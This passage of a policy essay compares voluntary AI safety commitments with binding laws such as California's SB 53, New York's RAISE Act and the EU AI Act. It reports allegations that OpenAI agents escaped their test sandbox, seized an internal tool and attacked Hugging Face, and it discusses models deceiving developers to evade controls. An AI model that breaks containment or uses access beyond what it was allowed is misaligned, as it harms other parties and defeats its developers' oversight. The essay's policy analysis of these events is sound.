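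LASST relies on California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, which makes it an offence to access a computer knowingly and without permission. That law lets the owner of the computer sue, but Hugging Face hasn't sued. LASST therefore brought its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of other laws as unfair competition.

To use that route, LASST must show that it lost money or property. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the break-in instead of doing other work. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with a threat to its mission, as long as it wasn't simply preparing to sue.

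A California law in force since January 2026 stops developers from arguing that they aren't responsible because an AI acted autonomously. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". But the law leaves other defences open, and LASST still has to address the word "knowingly".

LASST alleges that agents used an internal software tool to reach the internet by 26 May and took control of the tool on 26 June. OpenAI shut down the compromised tool on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. LASST can argue from this sequence that OpenAI knew its test environment was unsafe when it resumed testing. OpenAI can reply that knowing about a leak doesn't mean it knew agents would attack another company. It calls the suit "completely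 without merit".

Neither case had reached trial by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven. Florida could get a ruling sooner. It sued OpenAI in June under state consumer law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September it asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Such an order would go further than any voluntary commitment the company has made.

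If courts in these suits punish companies for breaking clear promises but leave alone those that promised nothing, lawyers will advise developers to promise less. "We monitor every test" may become "we aim to monitor tests where appropriate". A law can prevent this by requiring companies to make the promise.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, backs voluntary rules with law for the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's previous AI safety bill in 2024, then commissioned an expert report. SB 53 reflects that report's findings, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

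The heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue passed the $500 million threshold in the previous calendar year, so they can miss a fast-growing company. Anthropic earned $386 million in 2024, so it would have been exempt from these duties in 2025, when it already had some of the most capable models in the world. By 2026 its revenue was far above the threshold.

California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24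 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Companies still choose what their frameworks contain, but the duty to follow them matters. The Midas Project, the watchdog that checked the Seoul commitments, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In May OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. It promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It assessed the later models under its older Preparedness Framework instead, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says the older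 framework has no assessment for loss of control, a danger that the Hugging Face break-in had just brought to public attention.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. It could argue that it assigned the tiers privately. A court would then have to decide from the text whether the framework promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them, whereas under a purely voluntary framework the dispute would have ended with public criticism.

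The penalty may still be too small to matter. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost at most $3 million. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or roughly $3 million every half hour. A public finding that it had broken the law could hurt the company much more, especially with business customers and governments.

SB 53 also has a large gap in its reporting rules. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack. This is because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but the hack injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows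 a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

That definition leaves out many of the near misses that would be most useful to officials. SB 53 mostly requires a report after harm has occurred, whereas pilots report near collisions so that regulators can act before a crash.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there have been no violations yet. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

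New York kept a shorter reporting deadline, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. It is also setting up an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The office may matter more than the deadline, because its specialist staff can read frameworks and ask questions all year, while an attorney general's staff have many other industries to watch.

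### The EU's optional code and binding duties

The EU has gone further by writing the basic duties into law. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has systemic risk. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

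The Code of Practice explains one way for developers to meet their legal duties. A developer that signs can point to the Code to show that it complies. One that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions. The Commission can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to meet the same legal duties as its rivals in Europe, whereas refusing to join the White House commitments would have left it with no obligations to the public.

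Mistral signed the Code even though it had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. The Code requires developers of systemic-risk models to write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. It requires much less public disclosure than the Seoul commitments did, so a company may satisfy the regulator while the public sees only a summary or nothing.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

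The main arrangements compare as follows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Heaviest duties start at | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
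| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

The maximum European fine rises with a company's revenue. For Anthropic, it would be about $138 million based on 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. If revenue in the second half of 2026 only matched the first half, the maximum based on that year would be almost $1 billion. Whether the AI Office will use such powers against an American company depends as much on politics as on law.

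### The case for staying voluntary

Supporters' first argument for voluntary rules is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect more than five years later. Zuckerberg and the White House produced the 2026 accord in about a week. A text written that quickly will have gaps, but companies can revise it quickly when a new danger appears.

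Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make this case most carefully. They favour technical and management standards that companies, academics and civil society agree on in specialised organisations, rather than promises that each company writes for itself. Engineers agreed on standards for the internet, mobile networks and encryption in this way. A standard is more useful than a principle such as "be accountable" because it can specify which test to run and what to record. Competing standards also let people find out which methods work, and a standard can spread across borders without a treaty.

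They concede that such standards don't bind anyone and that industry can capture the process of writing them. But they reply that critics often compare these flawed standards with an imaginary law, when the fair comparison is with regulation as it actually exists. An ideal law would be democratic, expert, quick to change and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. Democratic procedures take time, and the people who know most about the technology tend to have a stake in it.

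That is a good reason to distrust easy calls for regulation, but the examples from the internet are less reassuring than they look. Companies largely follow standards for connecting devices without being made to, while safety standards often need someone to check compliance. If a company ignores the USB-C standard, its plugs don't fit and customers complain immediately, but a developer that ignores a standard for biological testing still has a working model and gets it to market sooner.

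The Trump administration also cites competition with China, arguing that heavy regulation, particularly a different law in every state, would slow American developers and help Chinese ones. Trump's promise never to "stifle" the technology reflects this view. The libertarian Cato Institute has also welcomed the companies' self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the approach a positive step in many ways but cautions that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

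How much a law would help China depends on what the law requires. An American developer could lose its lead during a six-month pause, but not by filing an incident report within 72 hours. California's SB 53 hasn't visibly slowed anyone so far. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within nine months of it taking effect, though this is weak evidence about stricter laws because SB 53 requires so little. Chinese developers such as Alibaba are also regulated.

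### The case for binding law

The argument for law is that a careful company can lose customers to a careless competitor. If a law makes both of them test, neither gains an advantage by skipping it. Anthropic defended its weaker pledge to pause by arguing that stopping alone would let the least careful company set the pace, which is also quite a good argument for binding every company at once.

Law can also bind companies that don't sign voluntary commitments. DeepSeek has joined none of the main ones, but it has to comply with the AI Act if it offers a systemic-risk model in Europe. The Act would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company with few European assets, particularly one that lets anyone download its models. The AI Office could at least restrict official sales, and large European businesses might avoid a model that regulators had condemned.

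The Center for AI Safety warned that profit motives would weaken the Seoul promises. That warning has held up fairly well, since four leading developers have weakened their pledges to stop. A law would have made weakening them harder, because changing a law takes a public vote rather than a revision to a company's own document.

But this works only if the promise is written into the law. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its own framework, so a developer could drop its pledge to pause and legally continue training the next day. All three laws in the table set reporting deadlines that a company can't change, but only the European law also sets a fixed duty to evaluate a model and reduce its serious risks.

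Laws can fail too, which is a reason to be selective about which duties to make binding. Legislators can define an incident so narrowly that the most alarming one of the year doesn't count, as California did. They can set fines too small to matter much to a large company. They may also write a bad test into law, so that companies keep running it after researchers have found a better one.

### OpenAI's plan for a federal law

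Not all companies oppose regulation. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI proposed a federal law that falls between the two positions. OpenAI argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should decide the rules, and that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments".

OpenAI wants Congress to build on the laws in California and New York and on a similar measure in Illinois, SB 315. It calls this "reverse federalism" because the states try out the rules first and the federal government then adopts them. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, protect their model weights and hire an independent auditor every year, and they would face penalties for failing to comply.

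Before release, the most capable models would also have to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the federal centre that now tests them under voluntary agreements. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would make the final decision, then publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

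This would turn several voluntary practices into duties and replace many sets of rules with one. It would also give the public a published evaluation of every model above the threshold, which the current agreements don't. A company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to do so openly.

The weakness of OpenAI's proposal is the deadline. Suppose the law gave CAISI 30 days for each model, and five developers submitted models in the same month. If CAISI had staff for only two evaluations, it would let three models through unchecked. Congress could produce the same result every month by cutting the agency's budget. OpenAI does ask for more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers for CAISI, and it would delay the mandatory tests until the agency was ready. But a later Congress might not keep to those terms.

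OpenAI's plan would require companies to report incidents involving models they have deployed. About six weeks after OpenAI published it, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and it isn't clear that the requirement would have covered this attack. The plan also recommends that outside assessors regularly examine powerful models used inside companies, but periodic checks wouldn't give prompt notice of a break-in.

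In return, OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks. It has an obvious interest in this, since California has been a more demanding regulator than Washington, but the request isn't unreasonable. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for New York, and a strong national law could protect people in states without one.

### Attempts to override state laws

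Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. This improves protection if a strong federal safety law replaces weaker state ones. If Congress overrides the state laws and passes nothing else, developers go back to voluntary rules.

Republicans in Congress tried something close to the second approach in 2025. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. Supporters tried again in November with the annual defence bill. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed the plan, arguing that states must be free to use existing laws and write new ones as risks emerge. The final bill did not include the measure.

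Trump then tried to do some of this without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

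Congress has been equally reluctant to write safety rules of its own. On 29 September 2026, the day of the accord, Senate opponents blocked a bill on AI safety reviews. That left the United States with a voluntary national accord, a few state laws, and a federal government that had tried to weaken those laws.

### Do voluntary rules lead to law or replace it?

The American record supports both answers. The 2023 White House commitments were supposed to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect. More than three years later, Congress hasn't passed any. The accord sets no date for legislation either, and a politician who wants to avoid a difficult vote can point to it and say the companies are already dealing with the problem.

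Yet in California voluntary practice made a law easier to pass. Developers fiercely opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. A year later the leading companies had published safety frameworks, partly because of the Seoul deadline, and SB 53 required them to keep doing what they already claimed to do. Its opponents could no longer argue that writing a framework was impossible or ruinously expensive. The law took less than nine months from introduction to signature, which suggests that legislation needn't be slow when it builds on existing practice.

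California and the federal government differed mainly in how politicians responded to the voluntary rules. California's legislators concluded that voluntary reporting was too inconsistent and made it compulsory. Federal leaders treated the accord as a reason to wait, and companies responded rationally to both approaches.

A government can decide in advance when to back a voluntary rule with law. The six signatories of the accord have promised to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Congress could pass a short law that makes audits compulsory from July 2027 for any frontier developer that hasn't completed one by then. Companies that kept their word would lose nothing, and those that hadn't signed would face the same deadline. The threat would also be more believable than one made in a speech, because carrying it out wouldn't require another vote.

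Some parts of a voluntary rule are not ready to become law. Researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model might escape human control, so a law that fixed one method could do harm. But legislators could already require a company to tell the truth about its tests, report a break-in within 72 hours, and let an auditor see its records. Those duties change little as the technology improves, and a company that breaks them can usually hide it. Legislators could leave the test methods to standards that experts can revise every few months.
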